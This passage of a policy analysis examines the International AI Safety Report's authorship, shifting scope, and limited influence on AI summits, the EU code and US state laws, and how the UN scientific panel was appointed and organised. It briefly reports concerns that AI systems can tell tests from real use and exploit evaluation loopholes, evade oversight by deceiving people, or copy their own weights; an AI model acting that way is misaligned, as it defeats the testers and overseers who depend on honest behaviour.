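| Senior advisers | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 8 | 3 |

The panel's 32 seats bring the total to 92 people, and the paper version of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) also has 92 authors.

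The three critics are Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, and two of its senior advisers, Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued together that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Acemoglu has argued that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes.

Under this rule, six of the 33 writers come from catastrophic-risk organisations. A looser rule would also count writers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Epoch AI and Telic Research, which are close to that community but do broader work, bringing the total to ten. Those ten would include all but two of the writers from non-profits and think tanks. Writers at universities lean less clearly in one direction, although some also work on catastrophic risk.

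Nearly all the senior advisers are academics, and their affiliations also don't show their views. Four of the 24 (Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio on managing extreme AI risks. Sören Mindermann, who led the scientific work on the first two editions and advised Bengio while the 2026 edition was being planned, was also a co-author. Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore outnumber their critics among both writers and advisers, but are not a majority of either group. Some imbalance is to be expected in a review of risks from the most advanced AI, because its organisers will recruit people who study those risks.

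The changes between editions may matter more than the totals. Deborah Raji, known for research on biased algorithms, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models consume, were writers in January 2025 but are not on the 2026 list. The 2026 edition also drops bias and environmental impacts. It isn't clear which change came first, but the chair's power over scope reinforces his power over appointments. Once a subject is out, the team needs fewer specialists in it, and fewer people remain who would argue for bringing it back.

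The group of reviewers has grown. Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence because they had driven much of the recent progress. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the next, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the UN advisory body, was one of many informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

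### What the editions say about catastrophe and present harms

The simplest measure of emphasis is the number of pages each subject gets. The figures below come from the contents pages and cover only the sections on specific risks. Some could be off by a page, and the layout changed between editions, so the percentages are more informative than the page counts.

| Pages on | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
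|---|---|---|---|
| All specific risks | 22 | 87 | 51 |
| Loss of control | 3 (14%) | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 (9%) | 9 (10%) | 7 (14%) |
| Bias, environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global AI divide | 8 (36%) | 38 (44%) | No sections of their own |

Loss of control and weapons misuse together took up 23 per cent of the risk pages in the interim report, 22 per cent in January 2025 and 29 per cent in 2026. Their share rose in 2026, although the number of pages on them fell from 19 to 15, because the writers removed six other subjects that had filled more than two-fifths of the previous edition's risk pages. The writers also added one new section, on whether AI weakens people's ability to make their own choices. Most of the 2026 risk pages still deal with subjects such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, unreliable software and jobs.

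The claims about loss of control are cautious in every edition. The interim report lists it among the worst outcomes that might emerge, alongside mass unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism, and says experts have no consensus on how likely these are or when they might occur. The 2026 summary says the AI systems of the time could not cause it, but gives two reasons for concern. Systems were getting better at working autonomously, and more of them could tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss a dangerous ability.

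The wording on biological weapons became firmer as companies changed their behaviour. In the January 2025 chair's note, Bengio wrote only that earlier advances had produced more evidence for biological and cyber risks. A year later, he and his colleagues reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This does not establish that the models would help, and the summary adds that it is hard to know how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still limit people.

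The strongest claims in the 2026 report concern harms that have already happened. The summary describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as "well-documented", but notes that nobody has good data on how common they are. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. The report found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It generally expresses less confidence about larger and more distant harms, as one would hope in a scientific assessment.

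The report's treatment of disagreement has also changed. The interim report's highlights noted that researchers debated the likelihood of mass job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, often because they had different expectations about how quickly AI would improve and how societies would respond. In the 2026 summary, the entry on labour markets describes a disagreement among economists, but the entry on loss of control mentions none among AI researchers. Someone who read only the summary could miss that experts remain divided on loss of control. The 2026 edition does present uncertainty about progress in a new way, using four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that range from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

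The text is also more restrained than its chair, Bengio, was in his interview with Transformer at the 2026 launch. He said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer be "in total denial" about them. The report recommends no policy, but Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI.

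The chair has the final say over the report's content, but he does not seem to use it just to promote his own concerns. He complained that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power, yet the 2026 edition dropped the section on market concentration that the previous two had. He may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere, lost an argument, or decided that a consistent scope mattered more.

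### Who chose the scope

The report's scope affects what governments pay attention to as much as its findings do. It covers only the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Ministers who read it will learn about these systems and what could go wrong with them, but much less about facial recognition or how their countries could benefit from AI.

Governments made the first and largest decision about what the report covers. Britain's summit statement of 2 November 2023 gave it a "narrowly defined scope", the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models, and ruled out policy recommendations. Bengio had been named chair by then but did not yet have writers or a panel. He could have influenced the decision as an adviser to the taskforce, though there is no published evidence that he did.

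The rules issued three months later gave Bengio final authority over scope, and he first used it to widen the subject. The summit had defined frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced ones available. The interim report covered general-purpose AI, which only has to perform a wide variety of tasks. It also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, none of which the summit statement had mentioned. In his closing note, Bengio defended the limit to general-purpose AI, writing that he was "confident that this was the right decision", but conceded that the boundary was hard to draw. He asked for more on the environment and on the global AI divide, meaning poorer countries' lack of access to AI's benefits, and the January 2025 report gave both more space.

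Bengio could also point to government support for including human rights, fairness and privacy, since the Bletchley Declaration had acknowledged them as well as the dangers of frontier AI. But the decision to include those subjects seems to have come from Bengio, the writers and the panel. That is evidence against the view that he has steered the report towards catastrophic risks from the start.

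The 2026 report narrowed its focus to "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues said this was because careful analysis is most useful where the science is least developed, and because a narrower report would complement the new UN scientific panel, which could look at broader effects on society.

The first reason is sound, but it doesn't determine which subjects to keep. The 2026 edition has a section on AI-assisted scams, a harm that was already well documented, and none on biased decisions by the same systems. Someone could reasonably argue that the energy used by ever-larger data centres is a risk at the frontier. The definition left the team plenty of discretion. Much of the planning took place between February and July 2025, when Bengio had two special advisers for it, Mindermann and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, who was the lead writer of the earlier editions. Governments may have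 pressed for the change during the consultation that Bengio mentions, but no published document records that they did.

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended dividing the work between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years with heavy involvement from governments, as the IPCC does, while independent scientists would keep writing a fast annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They argued that one organisation could not do both, because a report broad enough to interest every country would be slow to write and give governments more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might also worry that such a broad report would dilute the discussion of risk.

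The same paper argues strongly against the report's narrow scope. It points out that the report left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies on a large scale. Many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as its risks, and a report that covers only the risks could amount to "an implicit prioritization" of other people's concerns. The paper says this could frustrate low-income countries, as well as China and France, and so weaken the response to the report's findings. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. Still, Pouget and colleagues regarded these limits as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project, and wanted the report to continue.

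Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, raised a more fundamental objection. System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe criticised the January 2025 edition for sorting risks into categories without explaining how complete the list is or how anyone decided what belonged on it. This seems a fair criticism of a document with so much influence over what counts as an AI risk.

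Dobbe's larger point is that safety is a property of the whole system, not the model. A model might answer medical questions reliably and still contribute to deaths if a hospital cuts staff and nobody checks its output. The January 2025 report acknowledged system safety at the start of its chapter on managing risk, but left it out of the executive summary and devoted most of the chapter to technical measures. It concluded that these measures offered no guarantees of the kind available in other safety-critical industries. Dobbe found this unsurprising and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If he is right, a report about making such systems safer omits the prior question of whether anyone should use them for high-stakes work at all.

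The 2026 edition addressed some of these objections about method. Its chapter on managing risk dropped "technical" from its title and gained an eight-page section on helping society withstand and recover from AI-related harms. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems, became one of the four core writers, and Dobbe was an informal reviewer. The edition also explains its focus more fully than its predecessor did, but not how the team chose those eight risks.

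The report's scope moved away from what its critics wanted. Dobbe had wanted AI safety connected to environmental damage, inequality and threats to democracy, and Seoighe had asked for more on education and human rights. The writers answer that other bodies can cover these topics better. This is reasonable, since a report that tried to satisfy everyone might be out of date before it was published. But their argument relied mainly on the UN scientific panel, which had no members while they were writing the 2026 report.

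## What governments did with the International AI Safety Report

Each main edition of the Safety Report came out shortly before an AI summit, so the summits' final texts are a natural place to look for its influence. Governments cited the report in Seoul in May 2024, when only the interim version existed. They did not cite the full editions published before the Paris summit in February 2025 and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 in the final texts of those summits.

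| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest main edition | Interim | First full | Second full |
| Countries behind the final text | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 87 |
| Cites the Safety Report | Yes | No | No |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Harm to the integrity of information | None |
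| United States signed the text | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States on the report's panel | Yes | Yes | No |

The country counts leave out the European Union (EU) and other international organisations.

### Seoul: two severe risks and a promise

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts. In the annex, the leaders said they intended to use assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Even with the qualification, this is the strongest commitment to the report in any of the summit texts. The ministers noted that the interim version had been published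 and looked forward to the final one.

The ministers described two kinds of severe risk from the most advanced models. One was that AI could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was that it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The interim report had sections on both. It also covered cyberattacks, which the ministers left out, and privacy, copyright and the environment, which they treated as matters for good policy rather than severe risks.

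They also agreed to work on thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, focused mainly on this agreement.

The interim report probably doesn't explain all this, because it had come out only days earlier. Officials could have learned from drafts, which their countries' nominees had seen, but they didn't need to, because governments had already warned in the Bletchley Declaration six months before of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The idea of thresholds is also unlikely to have come from the report, which recommends no policy. In Seoul, governments mostly cited the report in support of their earlier decision to commission it and keep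 it going.

### Paris: half of the report's subjects

The report's first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Three versions of the summit statement did not mention it: a draft dated 30 January, which the news site Transformer published in *Leaked*; the version that EU officials circulated on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025); and the final text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Diplomats were still adjusting small passages during those days, but the report's absence from all three versions suggests that nobody cut a mention of it at the last minute.

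The Paris signatories described only AI's effect on the integrity of information as a risk. They didn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. As Transformer pointed out, they also dropped the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. They did commend the two earlier summits and note the resulting voluntary commitments.

But the signatories took up much of what the January 2025 edition covered. They wanted to avoid market concentration, study AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, protect intellectual property, and give poorer countries better access to AI, and the edition had sections on all of these. They ignored roughly the half of the report that catastrophic-risk researchers care about most. The overlap on the other half is weak evidence that the report influenced them, since France had probably chosen the summit's themes well before the edition came out.

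The French hosts were openly sceptical about catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed them as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and judged that the summit had sidelined the report's scientists. France can't have overlooked the report by accident, because its national coordinator for AI sat on the panel that reviewed it. This is closer to Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision than anything in the report's drafting, and the host government held the power.

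The report's length may have been a lesser obstacle. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* put the edition at 298 pages and argued that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain summed up the problem as "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read), according to AI for Good, a UN programme on the uses of AI. The programme also found the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules".

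People who had worked on the report said it had failed to influence the summit. Bengio wrote that, given the science, world leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Stuart Russell called the summit statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Both men had reason to talk up any success, so their disappointment is good evidence that the report had little success there.

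Britain, which paid for the report, also refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. This complaint fits the concerns in the report, but Britain had held those concerns since before the Bletchley summit.

### New Delhi: a declaration without the word "risk"

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It took place about two weeks after the second full edition of the report came out on 3 February 2026. The summit's final declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety" (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*). In the closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led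 voluntary measures and technical solutions. Other passages cover access to computing power, economic growth, scientific research, skills and energy efficiency.

Once again, the summit declaration was nearly finished when the report appeared. A week later, officials in Brussels circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which was already labelled "revised" and is almost identical to the final version.

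India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and said that India had a key role in shaping global work on AI safety. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, he told reporters at the summit that there was "huge consensus" on the declaration and that India was trying to maximise the number of endorsements, which he hoped would pass 80. A host who wants everyone's signature has to leave out whatever an important country dislikes, so the declaration's silence reflects what 87 governments could agree on more than what India's government believed.

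The report did get its own hour-long session on 20 February. Bengio said the most important change of the past year was the arrival of AI agents, which work for hours or days with access to passwords and the internet, and so with less human oversight. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, argued that a country that builds no leading models should still care about their safety. Singapore makes no aircraft either, she said, but its airport depends on safe ones. Such countries are probably the report's most natural readers, since they can't easily produce the evidence in it themselves.

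Teo also mentioned a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. The 2026 edition covers such images and gave her further grounds for the law, which Singapore had passed the year before.

Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and former White House science official, identified a gap between the evidence and legislation. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises their proposal that scientists describe possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. Their diagnosis is sensible, because the Safety Report's mandate stops its writers from offering the ready-made solutions that, in Kingdon's account, policy change usually depends on.

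### Why the United States left

Twenty-nine countries nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, according to Bengio's summary, down from 30 on the UK's earlier list. The United States left, and a list from IISD, a research institute that follows sustainable-development policy, shows no other departures.

American support had weakened in stages. Under President Biden, the United States signed all three Seoul texts and nominated a panel member. Thirty-three countries and organisations were behind the January 2025 edition, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), and the United States was still among them. Donald Trump had been president for nine days when that edition appeared. Two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025), and the United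 States did not sign the summit's statement.

The United States stopped backing the report itself at some point after July 2025. According to Bengio, it commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to put its name to the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why.

The United States may have left the list as part of a general retreat from international bodies, or because it objected to the report's focus on risk. It left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, and opposed the UN scientific panel the following month. But less than three weeks after the Safety Report came out, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a non-binding international text on AI that didn't mention risk. The report is non-binding too, and nominees give only technical feedback, so staying on the list wouldn't have committed the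 United States to anything. This makes the second explanation more likely, although nobody in the American government has confirmed it.

The US departure had little practical effect on the report, since the writers never needed American approval and American companies still reviewed the draft. It matters more for the report's influence, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the government best placed to regulate them no longer wants to endorse the evidence.

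### Rules and official papers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is the official text that most resembles the Safety Report. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and the code gives them a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies with the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed there would be five to fifteen of them.

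Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, companies must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to tell the authorities. Such breaches include cases in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage.

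The 2026 edition has a section on each of the four risks, or something close to it. Yet Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) never cite the Safety Report in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, though they name a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. They say their list of risks takes account of "international approaches", and refer to recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that already mentions weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control almost word for word. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report appeared, so the EU had settled on its main risks before Bengio's team had published anything.

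The code also contains a version of the "evidence dilemma". Samwald and colleagues favour caution, invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but EU treaties have contained that principle since the 1990s. The phrase itself does not appear in the code or in the Paris and New Delhi texts.

California's rules have a similar history. In February 2024 a state senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their policy report, published in June 2025, drew on the Safety Report among much other research. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and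 report critical incidents to the state, and New York has a similar law.

The Safety Report may have helped California's experts make their case, but it can't have started the process, since SB 1047 came three months before the interim version. The duty to publish a framework also looks a lot like what AI companies had volunteered to do in Seoul. Bengio and colleagues found that by 2025, 12 companies had published or updated such frameworks, and a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn these practices into law. In this area of policy, the Safety Report mainly recorded a change that others had begun.

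There is stronger evidence that the report influenced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety from a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The Singapore Consensus explicitly builds on the Safety Report and sorts research into how to build trustworthy systems, how to assess their risks and how to keep control of them after release. But researchers wrote the document, and it doesn't commit any government to fund anything.

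National government websites tend to cite the report in less detail. Australia's industry department has a page on the 2026 edition that names the Australian panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed, but announces no policy. Its examples of AI risks are cyberattacks, misleading information and changes to the labour market. Although the department drew on the report's authority, its page does not mention the sections on biological weapons and loss of control, and so passes on little of what catastrophic-risk researchers most wanted governments to hear.

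### When the same people write both documents

When an official text contains ideas similar to those in the Safety Report, the ideas may have come from the report or from a person who worked on both. Enough people worked on both to make this a serious problem for tracing the report's influence.

| Person | Role in the Safety Report | Role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chaired the EU code's group on technical safeguards; co-wrote the Singapore Consensus |
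| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer of the earlier editions; adviser on the 2026 edition | Vice-chair of the same EU group |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chaired the EU code's group on companies' internal governance; co-rapporteur of the UN advisory body |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer in 2026 | Vice-chair of Schaake's EU group |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | Co-wrote the advice to California's governor |
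| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Informal reviewer in 2026 | Co-led the group that wrote it |

The EU code is the clearest case. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the safety chapter to Bengio, Schaake and Matthias Samwald, with six vice-chairs. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier to lead the drafting. That puts the appointment in autumn 2024, when Bengio was also finishing the first full edition of the Safety Report. Because he helped lead the drafting, he could bring his views into the code without citing himself.

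Even so, he didn't control it. The chairs worked through several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Bengio's group dealt with technical measures for reducing risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald's group handled risk assessment, which probably included the list of four risks.

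The code may also have influenced the report. The code's drafters put four risks in the compulsory list and moved discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power to a longer list of examples for companies to consider. During the same months, Bengio and Privitera were planning the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which dropped its sections on those subjects. This could be a coincidence, or both documents could reflect a view that the two men already held. If the code did affect the report, some of the resemblance between them did not come from the report's influence on governments.

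Bengio, acting as an individual, had publicly supported California's SB 1047 long before the state's experts read the first full edition of the report.

The Safety Report may have indirectly helped Bengio get his job with the Commission. The Commission wanted independent experts acceptable to many governments, and chairing the report made him an even more obvious choice. But he already had a Turing Award and an advisory role with the British government, so he might well have been chosen anyway. If chairing the report did help, its main benefit to him was a place among drafters who could write obligations instead of summarising research.

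### Did the report set any government's agenda?

The best case that the report influenced governments starts with the weakness of summit declarations as a measure of influence. Host governments write them to attract signatures, and a country can sign a bland text while its officials take the report seriously. Some of those officials sit on the Expert Advisory Panel and read drafts months before publication, so the report could change their thinking without being cited. Twenty-nine countries, including China, still nominate people to the panel after two summits that ignored the report's most serious warnings. The Singapore Consensus shows that researchers can build on the report. An accident could also still open one of Kingdon's windows of opportunity, and governments would then have a review they already accept as respectable.

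All of this is plausible, but most of it concerns influence that nobody has yet observed. The argument against the report's influence is based on timing. Governments named misuse and loss of control as risks at Bletchley, the EU wrote them into law, and a California senator drafted a bill on catastrophic harm, all before the interim report existed. The Paris and New Delhi summits came later, so the report could have changed what governments discussed there. By then its evidence on several risks had grown stronger, but governments wrote less about those risks after each summit. A change of government in Washington and the preferences of the French and Indian hosts explain that trend far better than anything in the report.

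The case against is stronger so far. The Safety Report has given governments a respected account of risks that some already wanted to discuss, but it has not led the others to discuss them. The most demanding rules Bengio helped write on those risks are in the EU code, which he worked on through a separate appointment.

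## How the UN scientific panel was appointed and what its co-chairs control

Yoshua Bengio has less authority over the text of the UN scientific panel's reports than over that of the Safety Report. He co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, and they need the agreement of most of the other 38 members. But governments gave the panel very few rules, so the people who run it in its first years have unusual freedom to decide how it works.

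### One list and one vote

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's FAQ. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Amandeep Singh Gill runs the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which succeeded the office that had picked the UN advisory body. The UN published its criteria but does not seem to have published a shortlist or any scores.

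Guterres's list of 40 names became public on 4 February 2026, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February. Governments could not remove individual names, so Guterres and his reviewers had most of the power over who sat on the panel.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

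The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and quotes her saying AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

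This complaint is odd because the panel can't recommend policy. The United States had also let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might refer to its members or its design, and she does not seem to have explained which.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov was a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank, and Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest. Because all 40 experts were on a single list, the Ukrainian delegate could object to him only by withholding support from all of them. The UN's account does not explain the positions of Paraguay or Tunisia.

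Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc. Its delegate regretted that anyone had called a vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping global AI governance. China separately asked the panel to treat as a "core issue" capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack skills, data and computing power. Most of the panel's political support therefore came from governments that wanted access to expertise and technology, and none of the reasons they gave in the debate concerned catastrophe.

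### Who the 40 members are

The table sorts the members by main employer and main field, using the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| Main employer | Members | Main field | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 29 | Machine learning and other computer science | 14 |
| Large US technology firm | 4 | Ethics, governance and effects on society | 10 |
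| Other company | 3 | AI for science, health or development | 8 |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | Language technology | 4 |
| Not stated | 2 | How people interact with computers | 4 |

Some of these placements are debatable because several members work in more than one field. AI Singapore, a national programme, counts here as a research institute.

Bengio is the only member who clearly qualifies as a catastrophic-risk researcher. Two others come close. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on the "alignment and democratic governance" of advanced AI, which is relevant to loss of control but also to ordinary reliability. Qinghua Lu, of Australia's national science agency, contributes to national and international work on AI safety. Even counting both, only three of the 40 members would be catastrophic-risk researchers. The members' biographies are only a few lines long, so they could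 easily omit that someone worries about catastrophe without specialising in it.

The panel has more employees of large American technology companies than catastrophic-risk researchers. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke also counts four such employees. By contrast, the 2026 Safety Report had no writers who worked at AI companies.

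The United States is better represented on the panel than its vote might suggest. The resolution allows at most two members of any nationality, and the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are both university professors. Four members of other nationalities also have their main posts at American universities. These six and the panel's four company employees, who all work for American companies, make up a quarter of the panel.

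### How Bengio and Ressa got the chair

The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026. One co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, so the two were not competing for the same position. The UN's published account does not include a vote count or list any other candidates.

Bengio was an obvious choice because he had chaired the Safety Report and had already advised Guterres as a member of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Ressa had campaigned for years against disinformation and for press freedom, and had faced online attacks and prosecutions in the Philippines.

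The election matters because elected co-chairs owe their position to their colleagues and can claim to speak for them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes an earlier plan, a draft resolution from March 2025, under which Secretary-General Guterres would have appointed both chairs. Because so few of the panel's members specialise in catastrophic risk, they probably voted for Bengio for his scientific standing and experience, not to promote that subject.

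### What governments fixed and what they left open

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Several of its 12 numbered paragraphs deal mainly with the Global Dialogue.

| Matter | Fixed in the resolution | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One summary report a year, which the panel presents at the Global Dialogue; thematic briefs "as it deems necessary" | The outline of the report; the number and subjects of briefs |
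| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military | Which of these to cover, and at what length |
| Policy | Reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it | Where description ends and prescription begins |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs | Their powers and how long they serve |
| Writing | Members must take part in meetings, drafting and reviewing | Who writes what, who reviews it and how to settle disagreements |
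| Governments | Co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views | How much weight to give those views |

The gaps came from disagreement among governments. Oweke recalls from the negotiations that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text.

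Other proposals would have given the co-chairs much less control. Under the March 2025 draft, a committee of 20 experts would have defined the research areas and set up the working groups. Morse and colleagues wanted the resolution itself to create four groups, including one on AI capabilities and risks that would have covered malicious use and loss of control, among other subjects. They also proposed a council of 40 governments that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority. The final resolution includes none of these provisions, so the panel's structure doesn't guarantee a place for catastrophic risk, but governments also can't edit what the panel writes about it.

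### Writing the rules

The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how experts prepare and approve reports, and how the body reaches decisions. A smaller bureau administers these rules. The UN scientific panel has no plenary, so in Oweke's analysis its co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write the rules and apply them. As of July 2026, the panel's published lists of members named no vice-chairs, which would leave the work to the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa.

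Control over working methods could be a stronger form of agenda power than control over any passage in a report. A rule about who drafts, or what happens when members disagree, affects every report until someone changes it, whereas a sentence about loss of control has to pass review each year and governments can ignore it once it is published. Such a rule can also produce what Bachrach and Baratz call nondecisions, in which issues are kept from coming up for decision. Later co-chairs will inherit these rules, and most institutions find it easier to keep a working method than to reopen it.

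The resolution requires the panel to elect co-chairs but does not give them the power to make rules, so Oweke's analysis needs qualifying. In practice, the members seem to have made the rules together. The best account is Bengio's briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June, available as a machine-made transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

According to Bengio, the panel as a whole chose seven working groups:

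- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join, and anyone could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. In each group, a volunteer kept the work on schedule but had no extra say. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, members set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions between the full panel's weekly meetings.

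One of the seven groups has child safety in its title, but none has catastrophic risk or loss of control. Those two subjects could still fit under security, reliability or AI science. If Bengio had been using procedure as co-chair to promote them, he would probably have wanted a separate group for them, but he either didn't ask for one or didn't get it.

The rule on disagreement may be the most important. In Madrid, members asked what would happen if one member's objection to a statement held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the final text and either sign off or have their disagreement stated at the end. No one could veto what most members accepted. All the members signed off on the preliminary report.

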